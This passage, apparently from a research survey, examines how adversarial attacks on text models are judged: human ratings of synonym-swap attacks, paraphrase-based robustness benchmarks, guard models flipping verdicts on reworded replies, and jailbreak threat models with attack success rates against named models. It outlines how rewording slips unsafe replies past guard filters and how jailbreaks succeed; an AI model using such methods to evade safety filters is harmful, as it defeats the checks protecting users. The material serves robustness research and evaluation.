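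In a test of suspicion, raters read a mix of film reviews altered by TextFooler and unaltered ones, each about a sentence long, and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2 percent of the time overall, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They flagged 57.0 percent of the altered reviews and 18.6 percent of the real ones, so more than two in five altered reviews passed as real.

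### What stricter thresholds do to an attack

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set the thresholds that the attack applies automatically. Raters first judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on these judgements, the researchers raised the minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. With that limit, they generated texts at five thresholds of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate the results. They chose 0.98, at which raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also rejected any change that made LanguageTool report a new error.

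The next table compares TextFooler with the adjusted attack, which uses the same search method. SNLI and MNLI are datasets of sentence pairs, and the model decides whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other. Nobody rated the texts from these two datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
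| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The altered reviews also became harder to tell from real ones, with raters' accuracy dropping from 69.2 to 58.8 percent.

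Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. With only that limit removed, the attack succeeded on 87.1 percent of IMDB reviews. The figure was 45.0 percent with only the sentence limit removed and 15.0 percent with only the grammar check removed.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This slightly overstates the result, because a cutoff strict enough to raise the average rating to 4 also rejects many replacements that a reader would accept. An attacker who can judge meaning by reading does not have to apply the cutoff. Chiang and Lee found that such filters often let through another form of the same word rather than a true synonym, and one of the adjusted attack's successes works in this way, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". The success rate for changes that preserve meaning probably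 lies between the two columns, but the experiment does not show where.

A second result, which is harder to dispute, is that looser constraints explain TextFooler's apparent advance over GeneticAttack. The TextFooler paper reported higher success rates, but GeneticAttack had required a word similarity of 0.75, so TextFooler had many more substitutes to choose from. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints on Rotten Tomatoes, GeneticAttack's search had the higher success rate, by 3.9 points with TextFooler's original constraints and by 12.0 percent against 10.6 percent with the strict ones. TextFooler's search is more efficient, however, since GeneticAttack's needs over 40 times as many queries to the model. Researchers who attack image classifiers avoid this confusion by agreeing on epsilon beforehand.

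### Voting on test examples

Readers can also screen texts before they go into a test. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the robustness benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* this way. They gathered examples from 14 attack methods for five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. The five include judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

For each task, 100 crowd workers tried a training batch of 20 ordinary examples, and only those who got at least 85 percent right could continue. Between 33 and 70 people qualified, depending on the task. Five of them labelled each altered text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four gave it the original label.

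Wang and colleagues report that around 90 percent of the generated examples were invalid because they changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their own breakdown does not support this. For the five attacks that replace or misspell words, automatic filters removed 77 to 85 percent of the successful examples before anyone read them. One filter dropped examples that failed to fool two other models, regardless of their meaning. Another dropped examples in which the attack had changed more than 15 percent of the words. The annotators removed a further 10 to 14 percent of the total, or 53 to 71 percent of the texts they saw.

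More than half is still a high rate of bad examples, but it may not hold for attacks in general. An edit that reverses the correct answer will make every competent model change its answer, so the example will pass the filter that selects texts that fool several models. That filter therefore favours invalid texts, while the limit on changed words presumably makes them less common.

The annotators also disagreed far more about altered texts than about ordinary ones. Fleiss' kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was between 0.60 and 0.74 for ordinary examples, depending on the task, and averaged between 0.11 and 0.38 for unfiltered altered texts. After the vote it rose to between 0.44 and 0.67, but some of that rise was automatic because the researchers had discarded the texts on which people disagreed.

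The models of the time still did much worse on the examples that passed. DeBERTa, the best of them, averaged 92.67 on the ordinary tasks and 60.86 on the adversarial versions, which also include some examples written by people or made by adding irrelevant text. The unfiltered attacks had therefore exaggerated real weaknesses.

A text can pass the vote and still look suspicious. In one pair of duplicate questions, the attack changed "influenced" to "infected", so one question asked which people you have never met "have infected your life the most". The annotators agreed that the two questions still matched, but a reader would easily notice the odd word.

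### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger survey that asked about the correct label as well as the meaning. They recruited 378 adults, 200 through the paid survey platform Prolific and the rest through professional and university networks. The survey used over 3,000 reviews of at most 50 words, some unaltered and others altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks.

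Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time. For each review, they said whether it was favourable, whether its meaning was clear and whether a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered reviews and had to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four reviews with the originals and rated whether the meaning was unchanged, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

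| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
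| All altered reviews | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that readers would put 28.14 percent of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. But readers also disagreed with the official label on 11.22 percent of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations explain only about 17 percentage points. The effect varied by attack. With BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than chance at identifying the original label. Results for four attacks, including TextFooler, showed no statistically significant difference from those for unaltered text.

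TextFooler's row helps to interpret the low ratings that Morris and colleagues collected. Here too, readers doubted that its changes preserved the meaning, yet they gave the original label almost as often as for untouched reviews. Calling a film a "sappy motorbike" instead of a "romantic ride" certainly changes the meaning, but many replacements are odd without turning praise into criticism. A low rating for meaning is therefore weak evidence that a sentiment test has the wrong label. In a task that depends on details, such as answering questions about a contract, the same replacements would be much more likely to make the original answer wrong.

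None of the nine attacks is best on every measure. BAE's texts seemed less suspicious than those of most other attacks, but they preserved the original label least well, as one would expect if BERT sometimes supplies a fluent word with the opposite meaning.

Readers found texts with more changed words less clear and more suspicious, but no less likely to deserve the original label. Readers who found a text suspicious picked out 45.28 percent of the changed words without knowing how many there were.

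Suspicion also rose steeply as clarity fell. Readers suspected 86.8 percent of the altered reviews whose meaning they found unclear and 25.5 percent of those they found very clear. The figures suggest that grammar errors raised suspicion too, although Dyrmishi and colleagues say they did not. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, and readers suspected 73.0 percent of the altered reviews for which the answer is listed as "no" and 44.6 percent of those listed as "yes".

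The researchers sampled reviews evenly across the share of words changed, up to 40 percent, so their sample may contain a higher proportion of heavily altered reviews than the attacks normally produce. The overall averages describe this sample and may not hold for the attacks' usual output.

### Degrees of suspicion

A yes-or-no question about whether a text is suspicious hides differences in degree, such as that between a review with one typing error and a review full of strange synonyms. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) instead uses a five-point scale, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Experienced Mechanical Turk workers rated 3,015 film-review sentences, about a fifth of them unaltered and the rest produced by four attacks. One attack,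 called Pruthi, introduces typing errors, and the others replace words.

The differences were small. Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, so on average raters leaned towards thinking that a person had written both. BAE scored 2.68 and Pruthi 2.55. TextFooler scored 2.24 and a version of GeneticAttack 2.23, and neither differed significantly from the unaltered sentences, though both differences were close to significant.

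This is a much milder judgement than the 60.33 percent in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Readers in that survey also suspected TextFooler more than BAE, while the workers here suspected BAE more. Tonni and colleagues do not know why the rankings differ. Part of the overall gap may come from the heavily altered reviews in the earlier sample.

Tonni and colleagues tried to reconcile the figures by turning their scale into a yes-or-no answer. If scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, raters suspected 27 percent of the altered sentences and 17 percent of the unaltered ones. If every score above 1 counts, the figures are 71 and 61 percent. They regard the second cutoff as closer to the earlier survey, but it matches only for altered text, because readers in that survey suspected just 21.43 percent of the unaltered reviews. With either cutoff, the share of sentences that raters suspected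 was about 10 percentage points higher for altered sentences than for unaltered ones.

The suspicion scores had almost no correlation (−0.138 to 0.023) with automatic measures of similarity between the original and altered sentences, including BERTScore. A limit on embedding distance therefore cannot serve as a limit on suspicion, which depends mostly on how a text reads by itself.

### The limits of asking people

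Human ratings depend on how the question is worded and what raters know about the test. Some earlier studies asked how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues advise against this because raters tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Tonni and colleagues repeated their study on a smaller set and told raters, truthfully, that altered sentences outnumbered the originals. The average score for unaltered sentences rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same score that altered sentences had received from raters who had not been told this. The ranking of the attacks did not change, so comparisons between attacks may be more reliable than absolute scores.

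Readers also disagree a great deal. Three people rated each of 315 sentences in the study by Tonni and colleagues, and all three gave the same score to only 43. Scores picked at random, in the proportions that raters used overall, would have matched on about 25. On 23 sentences, one rater was very confident that a person had written the text and another was very confident that a computer had altered it. The average distance from the middle of a sentence's three ratings, which can be at most 1.33, was 0.61, and random scores would give about 0.70. Agreement on individual sentences is not far above chance. Careless workers do not seem to be the cause, because three native-speaker colleagues who rated a separate sample disagreed slightly more, at 0.65.

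Judgements of meaning also vary. Morris and colleagues had ten people rate each pair, and on average about five of them chose the most popular of the five options. Averages over hundreds of texts can still be reliable, but a rule that accepts or rejects a single text based on one reader's judgement would often give a different result with another reader.

People are also too slow and expensive to judge every text an attack considers. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating of meaning and collected ten ratings for each text, which comes to 60 cents per text. With the strict constraints, GeneticAttack's search made about 4,430 queries to the model for each review. If each query tests a new candidate text, rating every candidate this way would cost about $2,660 per review. Researchers therefore use people to set a threshold or check the finished texts, and use an automatic measure during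 the search.

Tonni and colleagues trained models to predict readers' suspicion ratings, and the best predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the real ones. They then modified TextFooler to reject candidates that the predictor scored above 2.5. On 23 reviews for which the original attack had produced especially suspicious text, readers preferred the new version in 18 cases, and the mean score fell from 2.61 to 2.26. This sample is small and favourable. The predictor is also a model whose errors a search can exploit, a weakness Morris found in sentence encoders. A follow-up paper, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), proposes further constraints aimed at especially odd changes and reports that human readers confirmed an improvement.

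Suspicion depends on the setting and the reader. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that would pass in a kindergartner's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. Readers can also suspect genuine text: five of ten raters thought a computer had altered a real review that called a film "a formula family tearjerker" with a heavy Irish brogue. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people with professional proficiency in English identified altered text with 64.6 percent accuracy, compared with 54.8 percent for those with limited proficiency and 57.0 percent for those with native proficiency.

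These experiments are an unusual setting because the participants knew that some of the texts had been altered. Someone skimming reviews before booking a restaurant has no such warning and would probably notice less, while an employee trained to look for errors in phishing emails might notice more. A threat model that requires unsuspicious text therefore has to specify who will read it and where. If an attacker types straight into a chatbot and nobody else sees the message, the requirement does not rule out any attacks.

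## Paraphrase sets in tests of current language models

To avoid the cost of human ratings, researchers usually automate most of the process of testing whether current models answer consistently. They start with a question whose answer is known and have a program or a language model write variants of it. They discard variants whose meaning seems to have changed, often with the help of another language model, and compare the tested model's answers on the rest. This procedure doesn't measure the distance between a variant and the original question, and its results apply only to the variants tested.

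### What counts as a paraphrase

A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in other words. Unlike a small edit-distance ball, a paraphrase set can include both "A dull film" and "It bored me". But paraphrase gives only a yes or a no for each pair of texts, and a ball needs a number. Counting the rewordings that separate two texts would supply one, but nobody could list even the texts one step away, because a sentence has no fixed stock of acceptable rewordings. Small steps also add up. Most readers would accept each sentence below as a paraphrase of the one before it:

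1. The drug is safe for most adults.
2. Most adults can take the drug safely.
3. Adults can usually take the drug safely.
4. The drug is generally safe for adults.
5. The drug is safe for adults.
6. Adults can take the drug without risk.

The first sentence could describe a drug that harms a third of adults, but the last could not. A model asked whether the drug might harm some adults should therefore say yes after reading the first sentence and no after reading the last. A filter that compares each version with the previous one, as the BAE attack does, would accept the whole chain. Comparing every version with the original avoids this, although where the filter starts rejecting versions then depends on how strict it is.

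This risk arises in practice, because researchers apply alterations one after another. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 alterations in 11 families, which users can chain. One translates a text into another language and back, and Tran notes that the text changes more when the other language is more distant from the original.

Studies differ in how strictly they define a paraphrase. Strict equivalence means that two texts are true in exactly the same circumstances. This standard does not drift, because if A is strictly equivalent to B and B to C, then A is strictly equivalent to C. However, few rewordings meet it. Near-equivalence means that a reader would accept that the two texts mean the same thing, and it drifts as in the example. Equivalence for a task means only that both texts have the same correct answer. This standard does not drift if each text has exactly one correct answer,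 but texts that are equivalent for one task may not be equivalent for another.

| First text | Second text | Strictly equivalent | Nearly equivalent | Question | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop opens at nine. | Nine is when the shop opens. | yes | yes | When does the shop open? | yes |
| The drug is generally safe for adults. | The drug is safe for adults. | no | yes | Could it harm some adults? | no |
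| Janet buys five pens at $2 each. | Maria buys five pens at $2 each. | no | no | How much does she pay? | yes |

### Variants that keep the correct answer

Benchmarks come with answers, so equivalence for a task is the easiest standard to apply. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a variant as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the variant keeps all the information needed to find it. Their alterations fall into four groups: damage to words (typos, split or merged words, extra spaces), padding at both ends of the prompt, added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and rewording. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

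| Model | Unaltered | Typos | Random extra spaces | Five quotation marks at each end | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 46.7 |

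Rewording, the only one of these alterations that most people would call a paraphrase, did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Most of the damage came from noise, some of it heavy. By default, the typo program gives each word a 50 percent chance of an error, whereas Navarro's survey reported typing error rates of 1 to 3.2 percent. Quotation marks caused the largest loss in the table, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which then scored about as well as guessing among four options. The model may have failed to give its answers in the required form more often than it misunderstood the questions.

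Both commercial models date from 2025. Romanou and colleagues treat the GPT-5 results as a lower bound because the model ran with minimal reasoning. More reasoning may not remove the problem, since Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three of the most damaging alterations fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points when it reasoned step by step.

They also separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, D is the question and P the variant. Then

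Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ]

The first term is large when the model gets some questions right and others wrong regardless of wording. The second is large when its answers to the same question switch between right and wrong as the wording changes. Suppose a test has four questions, and the model always answers one correctly, always misses another, and is right on half the variants of the other two. The total variance is 0.25, and each term contributes 0.125, so the brittleness score, the second term's share of the total, is one half.

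By this measure, wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (those with public weights) and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A very accurate model can also have a high brittleness score. For example, a model that always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, and is right on half the variants of the other two, has a score of about one half although it is right 99 percent of the time. The score also includes any randomness in the model's answers, because Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once.

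### Do rankings survive?

A single alteration changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They used GPT-4o mini to write 264,761 paraphrases of questions from six benchmarks, five for each question, and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the rankings stayed relatively stable.

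The two results are compatible. The 63 percent figure includes any change in ranking, even a swap between neighbouring models, and covers all kinds of alteration. For rewording alone, with no worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlations in *Brittlebench* were between 0.84 and 0.89. With six models, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.886. Paraphrasing therefore seems unlikely to move a weak model above a much stronger one, but a leaderboard gap of a point or two may depend on how the questions are worded.

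### Arithmetic with different names and number formats

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of problems from the GSM8K maths set. In 341 pairs they changed the characters' names, and in 336 they changed how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the variant. Changing a name changes what a sentence says, so the pairs in the first group are equivalent only as maths problems.

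| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These are shares of all pairs, including those whose original the model got wrong. Mistral must therefore have solved at least 63.1 percent of the originals in the number group and at most 36.9 percent of the variants. Han and colleagues discarded ambiguous pairs, but such a large loss from so small a change makes it worth checking by hand whether the substitutions garbled some sentences or the scoring marked down answers such as "18 dollars". The flip count also leaves out pairs where the model failed the original but solved the variant, so it doesn't show the net change in accuracy. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

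### Safety verdicts on reworded replies

Guard models are separate classifiers that rate the safety of a chatbot's replies. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example in which a guard model scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, below the cutoff of 0.5. They tested six guard models on paraphrases of chatbot replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of text for studying hate speech, and counted a reply as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

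The flip rate depended heavily on the original score. It was below 1 percent for every model among replies that had scored 0.75 or more, but ranged from 36 to 75 percent among those that had scored 0.25 or less. Pinneri and Louizos consider flips among confidently classified replies severe failures of understanding, because a reworded unsafe reply could get past the filter.

Their average flip rates, such as 44.5 percent for the larger LLaMA Guard, weight the safe, unsafe and ambiguous groups equally, though the groups seem to differ greatly in size. One model's flip rate for safe replies was 0.06 percent, which requires more than 1,500 replies in that group, while rates such as 50, 60 and 75 percent suggest that some of the unsafe groups were small. The share of all replies that flipped is therefore probably far below the reported averages. Some flips among unsafe replies are also expected,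 because a reply may land in a small group with extreme scores partly by chance, and its paraphrases will then tend to score closer to the rest.

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average of the paraphrases' scores as the target often gave the lowest flip rate, but the models drifted towards labelling everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A more cautious target lowered the larger LLaMA Guard's average flip rate from 44.5 to 24.7 percent and raised its accuracy from 72.5 to 74.5 percent.

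### Errors of the writer and the judge

The studies above use language models to write many of the variants and to check them. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for *Brittlebench*, then graded them along with three human experts. In *Guarding the Meaning*, a single small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, produced the original replies, wrote the paraphrases and chose which ones to keep.

A paraphrase that changes the meaning makes a good model look inconsistent. If each reply has ten paraphrases, and 5 percent of the paraphrases that pass the filter have a different correct verdict from the original, about 40 percent of the replies will have at least one such paraphrase. A guard model that never errs will change its verdict on all of those replies. As the tested model improves, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded failures, as with the sentence encoders that Morris studied.

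Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They report precision of over 90 percent, but only when they kept just the judge's most confident verdicts, which covered 6.5 percent of the truly similar pairs. Without that filter, at the similarity level they adopted, 64 percent of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. Precision is probably higher in practice, because only a quarter of the test pairs were truly similar, and the share of good paraphrases among those it screens is likely larger. If that share is 80 percent, the same error rates imply that about 96 percent of the paraphrases it accepts are good. This estimate assumes that the judge is as reliable on its own paraphrases as on other people's sentences.

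Some of the printed examples may not preserve the original meaning. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The first rewording allows authorized people in, and the second turns a legal statement into a familiar taunt, so a change in a guard model's verdict on either might well be correct.

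Paraphrases written by a language model can also make a test too easy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that these paraphrases may standardise the wording, or that models may handle text written by other models better than text written by people. Either would explain why Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on reworded questions than on the originals. Human rewordings are probably more varied, so results on machine-written paraphrases may understate how much ordinary users' phrasing matters.

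Judges given different instructions can also reach very different verdicts on similar alterations. For *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, deleted function words, or merged or split words, and judged that 99.8 percent still contained everything needed to answer. Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether altered texts meant the same as the originals, and for the word-level family, which includes the same kinds of damage, it judged that 74 percent did. That family also includes other alterations, such as replacing "of" with "off", so the two figures are not directly comparable. But part of the gap probably comes from the different instructions, since a question with missing words can remain answerable without meaning quite the same.

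Tran measures how well each family of alterations preserves meaning. Formatting, padding and conventions such as quotation style scored 1.00. All the alterations that a real user might plausibly introduce averaged 0.67, compared with 0.15 for a control group of alterations meant to change the content. The judge can therefore detect large differences in meaning, but the figures come from only six starting texts, and Tran says they do not amount to a validated score for each alteration. In one example, the judge accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", although a question that starts that way seems unlikely to ask for the city's name.

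Romanou and colleagues also found an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between embeddings of the original and altered questions. This score adds little evidence that the alterations preserved meaning if the encoder has the weakness that Chiang and Lee found.

### Averages and worst cases

A small change in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words on a set of 1,172 school science questions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points, or about ten questions, but changed around fifty answers on each model. If every change affected correctness, about thirty answers went from right to wrong and twenty from wrong to right. One model switched from wind, the correct answer, to snow when "of" became "off" in "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?"

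*Brittlebench* reports the alteration with the largest average drop in each group, which is not the worst case for each individual question. For example, a model that scores 80 percent under each of three alterations answers 80 percent of the questions correctly under all three if it misses the same questions each time, but only 40 percent if it never misses the same question twice.

Scoring a model on the worst variant of each question is stricter, but the score depends on the size of the set. If each paraphrase has an independent 5 percent chance of changing a guard model's verdict, the verdict will flip at least once for 23 percent of replies with 5 paraphrases and 64 percent with 20. Two studies that use sets of different sizes can therefore report very different flip rates for the same model.

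Small sets also miss rare failures. A model that fails on one in ten rewordings of a question has a 59 percent chance of passing five random ones. Even 200 correct answers in a row show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent. An attacker who can keep trying can exploit a failure rate that low. At 1 percent, 300 random rewordings have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the model gets wrong.

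Prompt variants written by people avoid the errors of a paraphrasing model, but they are still only a sample of the possible wordings. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) used an existing collection of prompt templates, removed by hand those that did not apply or changed the type of task, and reported each model's average score and its scores on the best and worst templates. They trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not covered in training. Scores measured overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. After ordinary training with one template per dataset, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.479, but scored only 0.210 on the worst templates. Training on many templates, with one template per batch, raised the worst-template score to 0.363. Across all the training methods, a gap of 40 to 57 percent remained between the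 best and worst templates.

### What random changes allow a proof to cover

A sample of variants can support a guarantee if the variants come from a known random process. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify that a model keeps the right answer on a chosen share of random variants. They alter prompts by changing the template's layout and by adding typos, invisible or look-alike characters, and markup.

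The proof works with the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds that of its nearest rival. Random changes shift the margin by some average amount and also scatter it around that average. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its average, whatever its distribution. In simplified form, the certificate holds if

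margin > average loss of margin + √(variance of the loss / φ)

where φ is the share of variants on which the model may fail. Suppose that the margin is 2.0, the average loss 0.5 and the variance 0.16. With φ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, so the model keeps its answer on at least 90 percent of random variants. If the average loss were 1.0, the right-hand side would be 2.26 and the certificate would fail, even with the same scatter.

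Zhou and colleagues found that the average shift is often large in language models. They reduce it by subtracting an estimate of the shift from the scores, which they call debiasing. This requires access to the model's internals but no retraining. The table shows the percentage of examples they could certify at φ = 0.1 before and after debiasing.

| Model | Layout changes | Typos and odd characters |
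|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 → 17.4 | 20.7 → 29.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9 → 36.4 | 8.8 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.4 → 55.7 | 32.4 → 63.8 |

In the experiments, accuracy stayed at nearly 100 percent on variants of the certified examples, so the bound is conservative. The correction lowers accuracy on unaltered prompts by an average of 1 to 16 percent, depending on the model and the type of change. The experiments included only tasks on which random changes had already lowered accuracy by more than 1 percent. The main experiments cover classification tasks in which the first generated token is the answer.

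A certificate from Zhou and colleagues permits failures on up to a tenth of the variants, whereas a certificate for a bounded number of edits covers every text within its radius. Anyone who chooses the variants instead of drawing them at random can pick the ones that fail. The certificate describes what users will experience if they make formatting errors and typos with roughly the frequencies that the test assumed, but it does not apply if the real mix of changes is different. Similarly, an average score from a paraphrase set does not describe what users will experience if they seldom choose its wordings.

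## Safety requirements that apply to every input

Evaluators who use edit counts, embedding distances, human ratings or paraphrase sets begin with a text whose correct response they know and decide which other texts should get the same response. This suits a requirement that a pharmacy's chatbot answer a question about a dose in the same way if the customer misspells the drug's name. The requirement is input-dependent, because it compares the response to an altered text with the response to a starting text. But the pharmacy may also require that its chatbot never explain how to make an explosive, whatever anyone types. That requirement is input-independent, because it restricts the output without reference to a starting text.

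Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, express the input-dependent case as

δ*(x) = max over x′ in C(x) of d( f(x), f(x′) )

where f is the model, C(x) is the set of allowed changes to the input x, and d is a distance between outputs. If δ* is small, no allowed change alters the response much. The formula cannot express the rule about explosives. A chatbot that explains how to make one in reply to x, and gives the same explanation in reply to every altered version of x, has a δ* of zero. To state an input-independent rule, a developer instead has to define a set B of forbidden outputs and require that f(x) is never in B, for any text x.

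An image classifier cannot have a useful rule that applies to every input. Rando and colleagues point out that it should label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" but should never give a cat that label, so whether an output is wrong depends on the input. However, a program that refuses every request obeys the rule about explosives, so developers also have to require good answers to ordinary requests, and that requirement again depends on the input.

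### The argument that robustness claims are ill-posed

If the main worry about a chatbot is forbidden output, it is not obvious what a claim that the chatbot is robust covers. The case that such claims are ill-posed, meaning that they have no definite content to test, rests on four premises:

1. A robustness claim needs an allowed set, because otherwise nobody can say which failures would refute it.
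2. For image classifiers, a ball around the input supplied the allowed set.
3. No distance between texts does the same work.
4. A rule such as "never give this help" has no starting text for other texts to be near.

Rando and colleagues come closest to making this argument, although they call the problems "less clearly defined" rather than ill-posed. In their account, image researchers limited how far an attacker could change each picture because the safety property depended on the input. The attacker had to leave a cat recognisable, since replacing it with a dog is not an interesting attack. Harmful output should never occur, whatever the input, so they see no similarly meaningful bound on a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers almost always let the attacker submit anything. Rando and colleagues find this difficulty in five of the six research areas they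 examine. The exception is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training data.

Threat models for language models can also include attackers who modify the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier. Anyone who could retrain a classifier could make it inaccurate, so nobody would count that as an attack. But someone who wants forbidden information from a language model does not mind if its other abilities suffer, so retraining it or deleting some of its weights is a serious attack.

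Rando and colleagues trace several practical problems to the missing bound. Certified defences and adversarial training for images relied on knowing exactly what the attacker could change. Developers of language models instead train against known attacks, perturb the model's internal representations, add filters or randomly alter the input, and nobody can state precisely how much security any of these provides. Searching for the worst input is also harder, since text is discrete and the goal has no formula. As of early 2025, people still found better attacks than algorithms did, so automatic tests gave little idea of the worst case. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress.

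Removing the bound still leaves open what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues conclude that no universal standard exists for which prompts are valid attacks. They point out that if any input leading to harmful content counted as a successful attack, then so would a prompt consisting of "please repeat" and some harmful text, although it reveals no meaningful new weakness.

Schwinn and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently. They say that constraints on the attacker both reflect practical limits, such as the need to avoid detection, and make a test meaningful, since an unconstrained attacker can typically get past any defence. They find that in most work on language models, the only remaining constraint is that the attacker must type text.

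A recent survey puts this freedom into a formal definition. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), define a jailbreak in three steps:

1. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse.
2. The attacker applies a transformation T, which may be any function from prompts to prompts, and submits T(P).
3. A judge reads the model's response together with P and returns true if the response fulfils the intent of P.

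Xu and colleagues place no limits on T(P)'s length, plausibility or similarity to P. They restrict only the attacker's access. The attacker may not retrain the model, see its training data or write the opening of its reply. They also don't show T(P) to the judge, because the altered prompt may no longer look like the original request. However, their later formula for attack success rate gives the judge T(P) instead of P, which might change the verdict.

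### "Any string" is an exact set

An allowed set is exact if anyone can tell whether an input belongs to it. The set of all texts is exact because every text belongs to it. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that reads at most 100,000 of them at a time, the set is also finite, with roughly 10 to the power of 450,500 members. The claim that a chatbot never gives a certain kind of help, whatever anyone types, therefore specifies exactly which inputs it covers, and one text that elicits the help refutes it.

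This claim has been false whenever people have tested it hard. Xu and colleagues ran thirteen published attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The attacks include automatic searches guided by the model's output scores, prompts written by other language models, and conversations that approach the forbidden topic over several turns. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for six of the models.

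| Model | Average of the thirteen attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2 | 79.5 |
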